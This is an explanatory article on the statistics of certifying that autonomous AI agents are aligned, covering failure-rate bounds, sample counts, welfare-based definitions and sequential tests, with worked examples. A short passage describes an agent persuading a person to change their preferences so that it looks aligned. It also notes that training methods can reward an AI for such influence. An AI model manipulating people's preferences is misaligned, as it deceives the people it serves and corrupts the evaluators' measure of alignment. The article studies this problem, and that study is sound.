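# What it takes to certify that autonomous agents are aligned: samples, computation, time, knowledge and number of agents

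## What a certificate of alignment says

An autonomous agent is a computer program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It may read files, run code, send messages or spend money. An agent is aligned when it behaves as people intend. A certificate of alignment states that an agent, or a group of agents, reaches a given level of good behaviour, and gives the chance that this claim is wrong. Producing one requires running the agent many times, using computing time, gathering knowledge about the world in which it acts, or asking many people what they want. Computer scientists and statisticians have worked out how much is enough for several of these requirements, and the unavoidable minimum for some.

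AI developers now have a practical use for such statements. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and public release. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI is also introducing safety cases, a practice from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational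 north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. One of their principles is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point unless "sufficient" is defined by a number, as it is in a certificate.

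### The parts of one claim

Suppose a tester certifies with 95% confidence that an agent causes a serious error in at most 1 of 1,000 tasks. This claim is about the agent's failure rate, the share of tasks that would end in a serious error if the agent kept working indefinitely under the same conditions. Somebody still has to decide where one task ends and the next begins, which errors are serious, and who judges them.

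The same agent could get a different verdict if it were judged by expected value, which is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. An agent that saves 10 minutes on 999 tasks in 1,000 and wastes 5,000 minutes on the remaining one has an expected saving of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 5,000, or about 5 minutes per task. It is useful on average, even though its rate of serious errors, 1 in 1,000, is exactly at the limit.

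That limit, 1 in 1,000, is the target level. How strict it is depends on the number of tasks, since an agent that handles 10,000 a day can meet it and still cause ten serious errors daily. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper in favour of quantitative guarantees, suggests that society could set the level as a curve showing how many adverse events of each magnitude are acceptable per year. It cites the precedent of civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

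"95% confidence" means an error probability δ of 0.05, which is the chance that the procedure certifies an agent that does not meet the target.

As worded, the claim lacks the conditions and dates it needs. The conditions include the pool the tester drew tasks from, the version of the agent tested, and the tools and permissions it had. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without the test driver having to step in. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, provided that it stays in the same operating domain. "Probably" is weak here, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure, so δ is about 0.37. The inference can also expire. Human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the old miles would then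 be poor evidence of how the car performs in the new traffic.

### What the error probability describes

At 95% confidence, δ is 5%, which means that the procedure has at most a 5% chance of certifying an agent that misses the target. This is not the probability that a certified agent is unsafe, which also depends on which agents are tested.

If 900 of 1,000 agents narrowly miss the target and the other 100 never fail, a test that passes 5% of the bad agents and all of the good ones issues 145 certificates, of which 45, or 31%, are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 are bad, about one certificate in 2,000 is wrong. If all 1,000 are bad, the test issues 50 certificates, all of them wrong. Because δ is 0.05 in all three cases, the tester also needs a prior to calculate the probability that a particular agent is safe. A prior is a probability distribution describing what people believed about the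 agent before the trials.

δ applies to the whole procedure, so it depends on the number of attempts. A developer might keep retraining and retesting a failed version until one passes. If 20 versions are all bad and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets a certificate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The developer may report the last test accurately, but the δ for the whole procedure would still be far above 0.05.

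### From trials to a guarantee

A trial is one scored run of the agent, and m is the number of trials. Most of the theory assumes independent sampling, meaning that the tester draws each task at random from the same pool and the outcome of one trial does not change the chances in any other. This assumption fails easily. If a tester writes 1,000 tasks from ten templates, and the agent either passes or fails every task of a given template, the 1,000 runs carry about as much information as ten. Independence also matters for safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components independently fail at most once in n uses, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Two independent monitors that each miss 1 bad action in 100 would jointly miss 1 in 10,000, but if they share a blind spot, they can jointly miss as many as 1 in 100.

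By Hoeffding's inequality, the average score over m independent trials, each scored between 0 and 1, differs from the expected score by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2mt²), whatever the distribution of the scores. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives m = ln(2/δ) / (2t²). With δ = 0.05, 738 trials are enough to estimate an agent's expected score to within 0.05. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes 18,445 trials by the same formula, because five times the precision requires 25 times as many trials. Lowering δ adds far fewer trials, since going from 0.05 to 0.001 with t still at 0.05 raises the count from 738 to 1,521.

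Certificates usually contain several claims. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is no larger than the sum of their separate chances of being wrong. Ten claims with δ = 0.05 each could therefore have a joint error probability of up to 0.5. To keep the joint figure at 0.05, the tester gives each claim a δ of 0.005, which raises Hoeffding's count from 738 trials to 1,199. The union bound holds even when the errors are not independent, so the same 1,199 runs can test all ten claims. It also solves the retesting problem if the developer decides in advance on at most 20 attempts and gives each a δ of 0.0025.

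Together, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, a concept from Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning. Suppose a company wants to pick the best of 100 candidate agents. If it runs 1,659 trials of each agent, all 100 averages will be within 0.05 of the true expected scores with probability at least 0.95. The company picks the agent with the highest average. That agent's true score may be up to 0.05 below its average, and the best agent's true score may be up to 0.05 above its average, so the chosen agent's true score is within 0.10 of the best agent's. "Approximately" refers to this tolerance, ε = 0.10, and "probably" refers to the allowed probability of failure, δ = 0.05.

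### What suffices and what no method can avoid

Each of these counts is an upper bound, meaning that that many trials are enough. The number needed may be far smaller, and we can't tell from the bound alone how much smaller. A lower bound is a number of trials that every method in some class provably needs.

Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 1 in 10, with δ = 0.05, and the agent has not failed in any trial. A one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality shows that 150 trials suffice, but a direct calculation shows that 29 do. An agent that fails more than 1 time in 10 has a probability below 0.9ᵐ of completing m trials without a failure, and 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047, which is below δ. For a target of 1 in 1,000, the same calculation gives about 3,000 trials.

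29 trials is also a lower bound for any method that passes flawless agents and relies only on trial outcomes. An agent whose failure rate is just above 1 in 10 gets through 28 trials without a failure about 5.2% of the time, so a tester who certifies on that record passes this bad agent too often. Refusing to certify on that record would also turn away a flawless agent, whose record is identical. A tester who can inspect the agent's internal workings, or who has a well-founded prior, may need fewer trials.

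Many theorems in the alignment literature give only sufficient conditions, which are easy to mistake for necessary ones. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) prove that a sufficiently accurate model of society can be used to compute a policy whose results are close to the best attainable. They do not prove that this is impossible with a less accurate model, and they acknowledge that later work may find a more efficient policy than theirs.

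### Agents that act over time

So far a trial has been a single scored event, but an agent's actions change the situation it faces next. The usual model of this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (descriptions of the situation), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and the chosen action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state.

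Suppose an agent looks after a server. The state is either "working" or "down", and a server that goes down stays down. Every day the agent installs updates or waits. A working server is still working the next day with probability 0.99 if the agent updates it and 0.95 if the agent waits. Each working day earns a reward of 1. Each day's reward is weighted by γ, the discount factor, relative to the day before. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten days away counts for 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. The value of a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards. If a policy keeps a working server running each day with probability q, its value V, starting from a working server, satisfies V = 1 + γqV, so V = 1/(1 − γq). Always updating is worth 9.2, always waiting 6.9, and a server that never failed would be worth 10.

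The discount factor strongly affects what counts as good enough. With γ = 0.99, rewards far in the future count for much more. A perfect server is then worth 100 and the policy of always updating only about 50, so the same 1% daily risk that lost 8% of the attainable value before now loses half of it.

These values assume that the probabilities are known. In practice a planner works from a world model, which estimates the probability of each next state after an action, and the estimates will be somewhat wrong. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this error. It is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of each next state's true probability divided by the model's probability, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. If the updated server survives the day with probability 0.99 and the model's estimate is 0.999, the divergence is 0.99·ln(0.99/0.999) +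 0.01·ln(0.01/0.001), about 0.014. If the true probability is 0.999 and the model's estimate is 0.99, which is too pessimistic, the divergence is about 0.007. The divergence is infinite when the model gives probability zero to something that can happen, which suits safety work because the missed possibility is often the one that matters.

Divergence is useful because it limits the error in any expected value that a planner computes from the model. By one such limit, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove, a divergence of 0.014 for the server guarantees that the estimated chance of a working day is off by at most 0.17. The actual error is 0.009. The guarantee is very loose in this case because it has to hold for every pair of distributions with that divergence. Small errors also accumulate over time. With γ = 0.9, the policy of always updating has a value of 9.9 under the optimistic model, but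 its true value is 9.2.

### Testing an agent and constructing one

Most evidence about alignment comes from testing an agent that already exists. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call this alignment *a posteriori*, meaning that people consider a system aligned as long as it shows no misaligned behaviour. They think this is inadequate where an agent would make decisions for a whole society, since one bad action could outweigh all the benefits. They propose alignment *a priori* instead, in which the designer builds the policy to come with a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same for AI systems more widely, with three components: a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces either a checkable proof, which holds relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability of a violation.

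δ has a different source in the two settings. When a tester examines a finished agent, chance enters through the draw of the tasks, and δ is the probability that the draw flattered a bad agent. In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's construction, chance enters through the planner, which simulates a random selection of futures and consults a random selection of people, and δ is the probability that these selections mislead it. An inaccurate world model is no part of that δ. Their theorem takes a limit on the model's divergence as a premise, and if the true divergence exceeds the limit, the guarantee lapses however small δ may be.

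Construction therefore takes fewer trials of the agent but requires knowledge about the world, which somebody has to check. Berdoz and Wattenhofer concede that measuring a world model's accuracy exactly requires knowing the true dynamics, and they suggest a conservative estimate instead. If that estimate comes from observations of the world, it has its own sample size and its own error probability, and the designer must add that probability to δ.

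## Definitions of alignment that can be measured

Certifying that an agent is aligned requires a definition of alignment that yields a number. Researchers have proposed defining alignment by counting failures, comparing the agent with the best possible one, or measuring how far people and AI systems agree. The same agent can pass under one of these definitions and fail under another.

### Failures and requirements

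Suppose a company lets an agent issue refunds, and above all wants to avoid paying people who are not entitled to one. Let D be the distribution from which the agent's tasks come. The agent meets the target level p if

Pr(the agent fails on a task drawn from D) ≤ p.

To use this definition, the company only has to recognise wrongful refunds, not know what the best possible agent would do. But the definition measures only how often the specified failure occurs. An agent that refuses every refund has a failure rate of zero, and a wrongful refund of $5 counts as much as one of $50,000.

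The company could add a requirement that the agent pays 99% of legitimate claims, and then further requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, build a definition on large collections of this kind and call it Aligned-PAC. Each requirement consists of a loss function ℓ, which scores the agent's behaviour (lower is better), a distribution D of situations, and a pass mark τ. A further distribution, T, gives the probability of drawing each requirement. The score of an agent h is the probability that it violates a requirement drawn from T:

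Pr over (ℓ, D, τ) from T [ average of ℓ(h, x) over x from D > τ ].

The ideal score is 0. Suppose T contains a single requirement with a pass mark of p, and the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then the agent scores 0 exactly when its failure rate is at most p.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers to explain why separate requirements are needed. To put invented numbers on their example, suppose that 1 situation in 1,000 is a hazard. Model A has an average loss of 0.10 on ordinary roads and 0.50 in hazards, while model B has 0.12 and 0.05. Over all driving, A's average loss is about 0.10 and B's is about 0.12, so A looks better although it handles hazards far worse. If the pass mark is instead 0.15 for ordinary roads and 0.10 for hazards, and T gives each requirement a probability of one half, B meets both requirements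 and scores 0. A fails the hazard requirement and scores 0.5, and a lower loss on ordinary roads would not improve that score.

This score doesn't measure how far the agent misses a pass mark, though Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also study a version that squares the excess. Its dependence on T is a more serious limitation. If T consists of a thousand near-identical requirements about stop signs, the car's behaviour around pedestrians goes untested. An AI system could help by proposing requirements, but it might have the same blind spots as the agent under test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that faithfully capture what people intend is still an open problem.

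### Distance from the best possible policy

A pass mark takes no account of what was achievable. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare the agent with the best possible policy, using one person's reward function R as the standard. A policy π is ε-value aligned if

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

where V^π(s) is the value of π from state s, and V\*(s) is the highest that any policy can reach from there. Take the server from the previous section, whose owner gets a reward of 1 for each working day, with γ = 0.9. An agent that always waits falls 2.3 short of one that always updates. It is therefore aligned if ε is 2.5 but not if ε is 1.

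Brown and colleagues define alignment by what an agent does, whatever its goals. They count an agent that maximises its own reward function as exactly aligned (ε = 0) if every policy that is optimal for the agent is also optimal for the human. An agent with a reward of 5 for each working day meets this definition, because it would update the server just as its owner wants. An agent whose reward is zero everywhere does not, because every policy is optimal for it, including ones that don't update the server.

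Because the condition covers every state, it can be much stricter than a limit on the failure rate. Suppose an agent makes a ruinous choice in one state, which comes up once in a million tasks, and behaves perfectly in all others. It is misaligned by this condition, but it would pass a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 tasks.

Brown and colleagues look for the shortest test that limits both the probability δ that a misaligned agent passes and the probability that an aligned agent fails. Without the second limit, a tester could achieve δ = 0 by failing every agent. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known state features, which they consider a mild restriction because the features can be arbitrarily complex.

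The definition leaves out everyone except the owner. If the owner's reward function gives no weight to the privacy of the server's users, an agent that sells their data can count as perfectly aligned.

### The welfare of a society

An agent that sets tax rates affects millions of people who want different things. For such cases Berdoz and Wattenhofer define a social Markov decision process, in which the reward depends on the utilities of all N members of a society. The utility uᵢ(s) is a positive number that measures how satisfied member i is in state s. A social welfare function combines the N utilities into one number, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer use the power mean:

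W_q(s) = [ (u₁(s)^q + … + u_N(s)^q) / N ]^(1/q).

With q = 1 this is the average utility. As q approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the N-th root of the product of all utilities, which economists call Nash welfare. It approaches the minimum as q falls towards minus infinity, so that only the worst-off person counts, and the maximum as q rises towards plus infinity, so that only the best-off person counts.

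The measure of alignment is the expected discounted welfare of a policy π from state s₀:

𝒲^π(s₀) = E[ W_q(s₁) + γ·W_q(s₂) + γ²·W_q(s₃) + … ].

Strictly, an agent is aligned only if it always takes actions that maximise this quantity. A probably approximately aligned (PAA) policy may fall slightly short. For any given state s, it must satisfy

𝒲^π(s) ≥ max 𝒲(s) − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, where the maximum is over all policies. In a society of one, the power mean is that person's utility whatever the value of q. Apart from δ, the condition is then the same as that of Brown and colleagues, with the person's utility as the reward.

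The power mean is less arbitrary than it looks. Berdoz and Wattenhofer start from a ranking of states and impose five conditions that are standard in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision:

- A ranking exists whatever utilities people have.
- The order of two states depends only on people's utilities in those two states.
- A state that everyone prefers ranks higher.
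- Everyone counts equally.
- The ranking stays the same if people express their utilities on different scales, as long as the scales preserve whatever comparisons between people are possible.

Under some small technical assumptions, the power means include every welfare function that satisfies these conditions. Rights, promises and fair procedures therefore matter only through their effect on people's utilities, except that they can break ties.

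### How q decides which agent is aligned

The five conditions do not determine q. Suppose a society of three people can be in state A, where their utilities are (0.9, 0.9, 0.2), or in state B, where they are (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). The average is 0.67 in A and 0.60 in B, so it favours A. The geometric mean is 0.55 in A and 0.60 in B, and the minimum is 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B, so both favour B. The ranking switches at a q of about 0.41.

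Suppose an agent chooses between A and B every day, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5. Under the average, always choosing A yields a discounted welfare of 6.67 and always choosing B yields 6.0, so only the agent that chooses A is aligned. Under the geometric mean, the figures are 5.45 and 6.0, so only the agent that chooses B is aligned. More trials can't settle which agent is aligned, because we already know what each one does. Raising ε to 1 would make both agents aligned under both rules, but the rules would still disagree about which agent is better.

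Limits on the harm to any individual or group can also protect the third person, as a low q does. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives rules that maximise average welfare subject to such limits, which somebody still has to choose. If nobody's utility may fall below 0.5, for example, the agent has to choose B even though A gives the higher average utility.

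Berdoz and Wattenhofer judge fairness day by day, because they apply W_q to each state and then add up the results. Suppose two people take turns, with utilities of (0.9, 0.1) one day and (0.1, 0.9) the next. The minimum is 0.1 every day, so a steady (0.4, 0.4) scores higher, although each person averages 0.5 over time by taking turns. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead applies a welfare function to people's totals over time. The best action then depends on what everyone has received so far, so the planner has to add those running totals to the state. The day-by-day measure doesn't need them, but it treats turn-taking as unfair.

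### Safe policies

Finding a policy close to the best possible may demand more knowledge of the world than anyone has, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer also define a weaker standard. A policy is safe at level ω if, in any current state, every action it might take satisfies

E[ max 𝒲(s′) ] ≥ ω

with probability at least 1 − δ, where s′ is the next state and the maximum is again over all policies. This rules out an action that makes everyone happy today and leaves them with a utility of 0.1 for ever after. The best attainable welfare from then on would be 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, far below a level of, say, ω = 5.

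A safe agent need not pursue the good future that it keeps open. If we measure welfare by the minimum, an agent that always chooses A leaves the third person at 0.2 forever, and discounted welfare is 2. Its policy is still safe at ω = 5, because the agent could switch to B on any day, which would yield discounted welfare of 6 from then on.

The condition also allows gambles, because it averages over the possible next states. An action with a 90% chance of keeping B available and a 10% chance of permanent ruin has an expected best future of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, which satisfies the condition. The formal definition only requires a good future to remain available on average. This is weaker than the version on the project page, where Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe a safe policy as one whose every action keeps social welfare above a threshold.

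### What the welfare definition assumes

Everything so far has treated the three people's utilities as if they were on one scale. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu guarantees that a utility function exists for anyone whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, but it doesn't fix the numbers. Squaring all of a person's utilities would represent the same preferences equally well. How far we can compare the numbers between people determines which welfare functions are open to us, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer set out:

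| What we can compare between people | Welfare functions that meet the five conditions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None (Arrow's impossibility theorem) |
| Gains and losses, but not levels | Average |
| Levels, but not gains and losses | Minimum or maximum |
| Levels, gains and losses | Average, minimum or maximum |
| Ratios as well | Every power mean |

In the example, the average favours A only if one unit on the third person's scale is worth less than 1.5 units on the others' scales. The geometric mean requires a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every utility leaves the differences between them unchanged, but the geometric mean then favours A by 1.63 to 1.60.

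*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to making humanity's combined preferences the target of alignment, partly because the usual justifications assume that different people's preferences can be compared. It mentions partial comparability as a possible remedy. In the example, someone who knows only that the third person's unit is worth between 0.8 and 1.2 of the others' can still conclude that the average favours A. Berdoz and Wattenhofer reply that comparability is a philosophical question outside the scope of their paper, and that every system based on human feedback faces it. Even if they are right, their certificate is of little use to someone who rejects the comparison.

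They also assume that the members of the society and their utilities stay the same, since otherwise it would be unclear what an agent should promote in the future. Real preferences change, and the agent itself may change them. Suppose it persuades the third person to be content with A, raising their utility there from 0.2 to 0.7. A tester who asks again would find a geometric mean of 0.83 in A, and the agent that always chooses A would now look aligned. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward an AI system for this kind of influence. It compares eight definitions of alignment that allow preferences to change, and finds that each either tolerates undesirable influence or is too averse to risk. Berdoz and Wattenhofer concede that their assumption is open to challenge and say it is unclear how to model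 evolving preferences.

Finally, people have to report their utilities fully and honestly, which means observing and evaluating the entire state of society. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list this as a limitation and suggest that future work could let people see only part of the state. Even people who see everything usually give less information than the definition needs. Developers of language models mostly ask people which of two answers they prefer. In the example, this would produce two votes for A and one for B. The votes would be the same if the third person's utility in A were 0.59 instead of 0.2, but the geometric mean would then favour A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that one comparison per person cannot reveal which of two options a more egalitarian measure favours. Two comparisons per person can be enough,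 under mild conditions on the structure of people's preferences.

People may also exaggerate. If the third person reports 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B, the average switches to B. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that some rules remove any incentive to misreport, provided that utilities are weighted sums of known features. One such rule is a majority vote on each decision. In the example, the majority would choose A even if the third person exaggerated. But a vote ignores how strongly people feel, which a definition based on utilities was meant to capture.

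### Agreement among many parties

It's possible to avoid combining people's utilities altogether. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as agreement among N parties, some human and some AI, on M objectives. Objective j gives each possible state of the world a value fⱼ between 0 and 1. The parties don't know the true state, so party i has an expectation Eᵢ[fⱼ], based on its own prior and on the messages the parties have exchanged. They reach ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement if, for every pair of parties i and k and every objective j,

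Pr( |Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ εⱼ ) > 1 − δⱼ.

Suppose the objective is the quality of a plan, and ε is 0.05. Alice expects 0.80, the AI system 0.84 and Bob 0.76. Alice is within 0.05 of both the others, but Bob and the AI system are 0.08 apart, so the group has not reached agreement. Ten parties with five objectives must satisfy 225 such conditions, one for each of the 45 pairs on each objective.

Earlier work on agreement usually assumed that all parties share a prior. Nayebi drops this assumption in both the conference paper and its extended version (2025), because an AI system cannot be expected to share a prior with every human on every task. Otherwise, the model is deliberately favourable, with parties who reason well and don't misreport. Nayebi argues that if agreement takes a lot of resources even under these conditions, it will take more in practice.

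The parties can agree perfectly and still be wrong, for example if they all expect the plan to score 0.9 and its true value is 0.3. The criterion also doesn't cover what the agent then does. Nayebi points out that an objective can represent whether an action is the best one, so that the parties agree on actions too, but an agent can agree about the best action and then take another.

### One society, several verdicts

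The three-person example had two agents, one that always chooses A and one that always chooses B, and they get different verdicts under these definitions. The table keeps γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5. For Aligned-PAC, each person has one requirement, that 1 minus their utility is at most 0.5, and the requirements are equally likely. A failure is a day on which somebody's utility is below 0.1.

| Definition | Always A | Always B |
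|---|---|---|
| PAA, average | Aligned | Not aligned (0.67 short) |
| PAA, geometric mean | Not aligned (0.55 short) | Aligned |
| Safe at ω = 5, minimum | Safe | Safe |
| ε-value alignment with the first person | Aligned | Not aligned (3 short) |
| ε-value alignment with the third person | Not aligned (4 short) | Aligned |
| Aligned-PAC score | 1/3 | 0 |
| Failure rate | 0 | 0 |

Moving the failure threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 would raise the first agent's failure rate from 0 to 100% without any change in its behaviour. Agreement in Nayebi's sense does not distinguish the two agents, because if the three people and the agent all know the utilities in A and B, they agree exactly on what each person would get, whichever state the agent chooses.

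## How many trials are needed to bound a failure rate

A limit on the failure rate is the easiest of these definitions to test, because the tester only has to record whether each trial failed. The test needs the fewest trials when the agent never fails.

### A clean record

The calculation that gave 29 trials for a target of 1 in 10 works for any target p. If a tester certifies an agent only after m independent trials without a failure, the error probability is at most δ when

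(1 − p)ᵐ ≤ δ, which means m ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p).

For small p, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so m is about ln(1/δ)/p. With δ = 0.05 this comes to 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact counts are:

| Target failure rate p | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
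| 0.0001 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
| One in a million | 2.3 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |

Raising the confidence level adds far fewer trials than lowering the target failure rate p by the same factor as δ. Going from 90% to 99.9% confidence makes δ a hundred times smaller but only triples the number of trials, because the number grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Making p a hundred times smaller multiplies the number by a hundred. At ten minutes per task, 3 million trials take 57 years of agent time, yet an agent that handles a million tasks a week may need a target strict enough to require that many.

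Safety benchmarks are far too small for the lower rows of the table. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. A run with no failures on that suite limits the failure rate to 0.14% with δ = 0.05. AdvBench is widely used but has only 520 prompts, so a run with no failures limits the rate to 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time. Robot tests are often even smaller. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that 20 trials without a failure only limit the failure rate to 13.9%, and 50 limit it to 5.8%.

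Like the 29 trials for p = 0.1, every count in the table is a lower bound unless the tester has other evidence, such as a prior or a way to extrapolate from mild failures to severe ones. Harder trials can also reduce the number needed. If a campaign of attacks would break an unacceptable model 90% of the time, two independent campaigns without a success are enough for δ = 0.05, since 0.1² is 0.01. Kaur attaches two conditions to this reduction. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last answer, they count as one trial. The tester also has to measure the 90% success rate on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and developers almost never report that rate.

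### When some trials fail

A single failure ends the zero-failure test, although it doesn't prove that the agent misses the target. An exact bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 covers this case. If k of m trials fail, the bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have had a probability of exactly δ. For k = 1, the tester can certify a target of p if

(1 − p)ᵐ + m·p·(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹ ≤ δ.

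GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, a procedure for testing agents whose internal workings the buyer cannot see, calculated the required number of trials for p = 0.05 and δ = 0.10:

| Failures | Trials required | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The bound was then applied to 12 agents that steer simulated robots, each run 10,000 times. A run counted as a failure if the robot did not complete its task or if it exceeded its safety limits. One agent that steered a car completed its task every time but broke the safety limits in 20% of runs, so measuring only task completion would have missed those failures.

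Only two of the 12 agents met the 5% target. A third agent failed in 4.60% of its runs, which gives an exact bound of 4.9% at δ = 0.10. But GS and colleagues wanted their guarantee to cover nine levels of noise in the robot's sensors and motors at once, so they used the union bound and gave each level a ninth of δ. This raised the agent's bound to 5.1%, above the target. One of the two successful agents failed in 2.9% of runs without noise and in 39% with slightly noisy sensors, so its certificate is of little use on a robot with noisier sensors.

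### The price of a small margin

Measuring a failure rate takes many more trials than showing that it is low. With δ = 0.05, 299 trials without a failure are enough to show that the rate is below 0.01, but estimating the rate to within 0.01 requires 18,445 trials under Hoeffding's inequality. The number of trials needed to estimate a rate to within ε grows as 1/ε², because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials.

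Certifying an agent that is only slightly better than its target also takes many trials. If the agent's true failure rate is q and the target is p, the number of trials needed to distinguish them is roughly proportional to p(1 − p)/(p − q)². The CORE-RL counts follow this pattern. Between 10 and 100 failures, the distance from the observed rate to the 5% limit shrinks by a factor of 2.9, and the number of trials grows by a factor of 7.4.

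Comparing models' failure rates takes many trials. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

The same problem arises when an agent has several options and a tester wants to certify the best one. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, studied agents that fail partway through a task and can then retry, check their work or hand over to another agent. To find out how many runs a certificate takes, they simulated outcomes with known success rates. Their rule certifies an action if its observed success rate, minus a charge for its cost, exceeds that of the runner-up by more than 2·√(ln(6/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of runs per action. Otherwise it gives no verdict. With δ = 0.05, it certified the best action this often:

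| Runs per action | True margin of 0.40 | True margin of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.7% | 0% |
| 64 | 40.5% | Under 0.001% |
| 128 | 97.9% | 0% |
| 256 | 100% | 0.002% |
| 512 | 100% | 0.04% |

The rule never certified a wrong action. Xu and colleagues prove that 8·ln(6/δ)/Δ² runs per action suffice for a margin of Δ. With δ = 0.05, that is 240 runs for a margin of 0.40 and 10,639 for 0.06. Their lower bound implies that any method that finds the better of two actions with 95% reliability needs at least 113 runs of each if the success rates are near 50% and differ by 0.06. A better rule might therefore need far fewer than 10,639 runs.

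In practice the margins are usually 5 to 10 percentage points, according to Xu and colleagues. In their pilot on 12 real failures, with 32 runs per action, no certificate remained valid after correcting for making several claims at once. Agreement between separate runs on the best action doesn't show that the action works. For one model, the runs agreed 85% of the time because every action had failed, and the chosen action succeeded in only 1.4% of cases.

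### Stopping when the results look good

These counts assume that the tester fixes m in advance. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding trials only while a certificate still looks feasible, but their table doesn't account for this. Suppose a tester checks an agent after 45, 77, 105 and 132 trials, allowing at most 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures respectively, and certifies it as soon as it passes a check. An agent whose failure rate is just above 5% passes the first check 9.9% of the time, but it passes at least one of the four about 20% of the time, twice the intended δ. Using a δ of 0.025 for each check would solve the problem, but the first check would then require 72 trials without a failure.

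Checking results more often makes a false positive more likely. The review *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated an experiment with no real effect and applied an ordinary 5% significance test at 100 points during it. At least one test was significant in 37.6% of the simulations, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the end. In its discussion of online experiments, *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that someone willing to continue indefinitely can raise the error rate to 100%.

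A sequential test is designed to allow early stopping, and the methods in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) even let the tester stop at any time, for any reason. For a target of 5%, the tester first picks a failure rate that a good agent might have, say 1%, and starts with a score of 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, about 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the true failure rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The probability that such a score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore check the score after every trial and certify the agent as soon as it reaches 20, with δ = 0.05.

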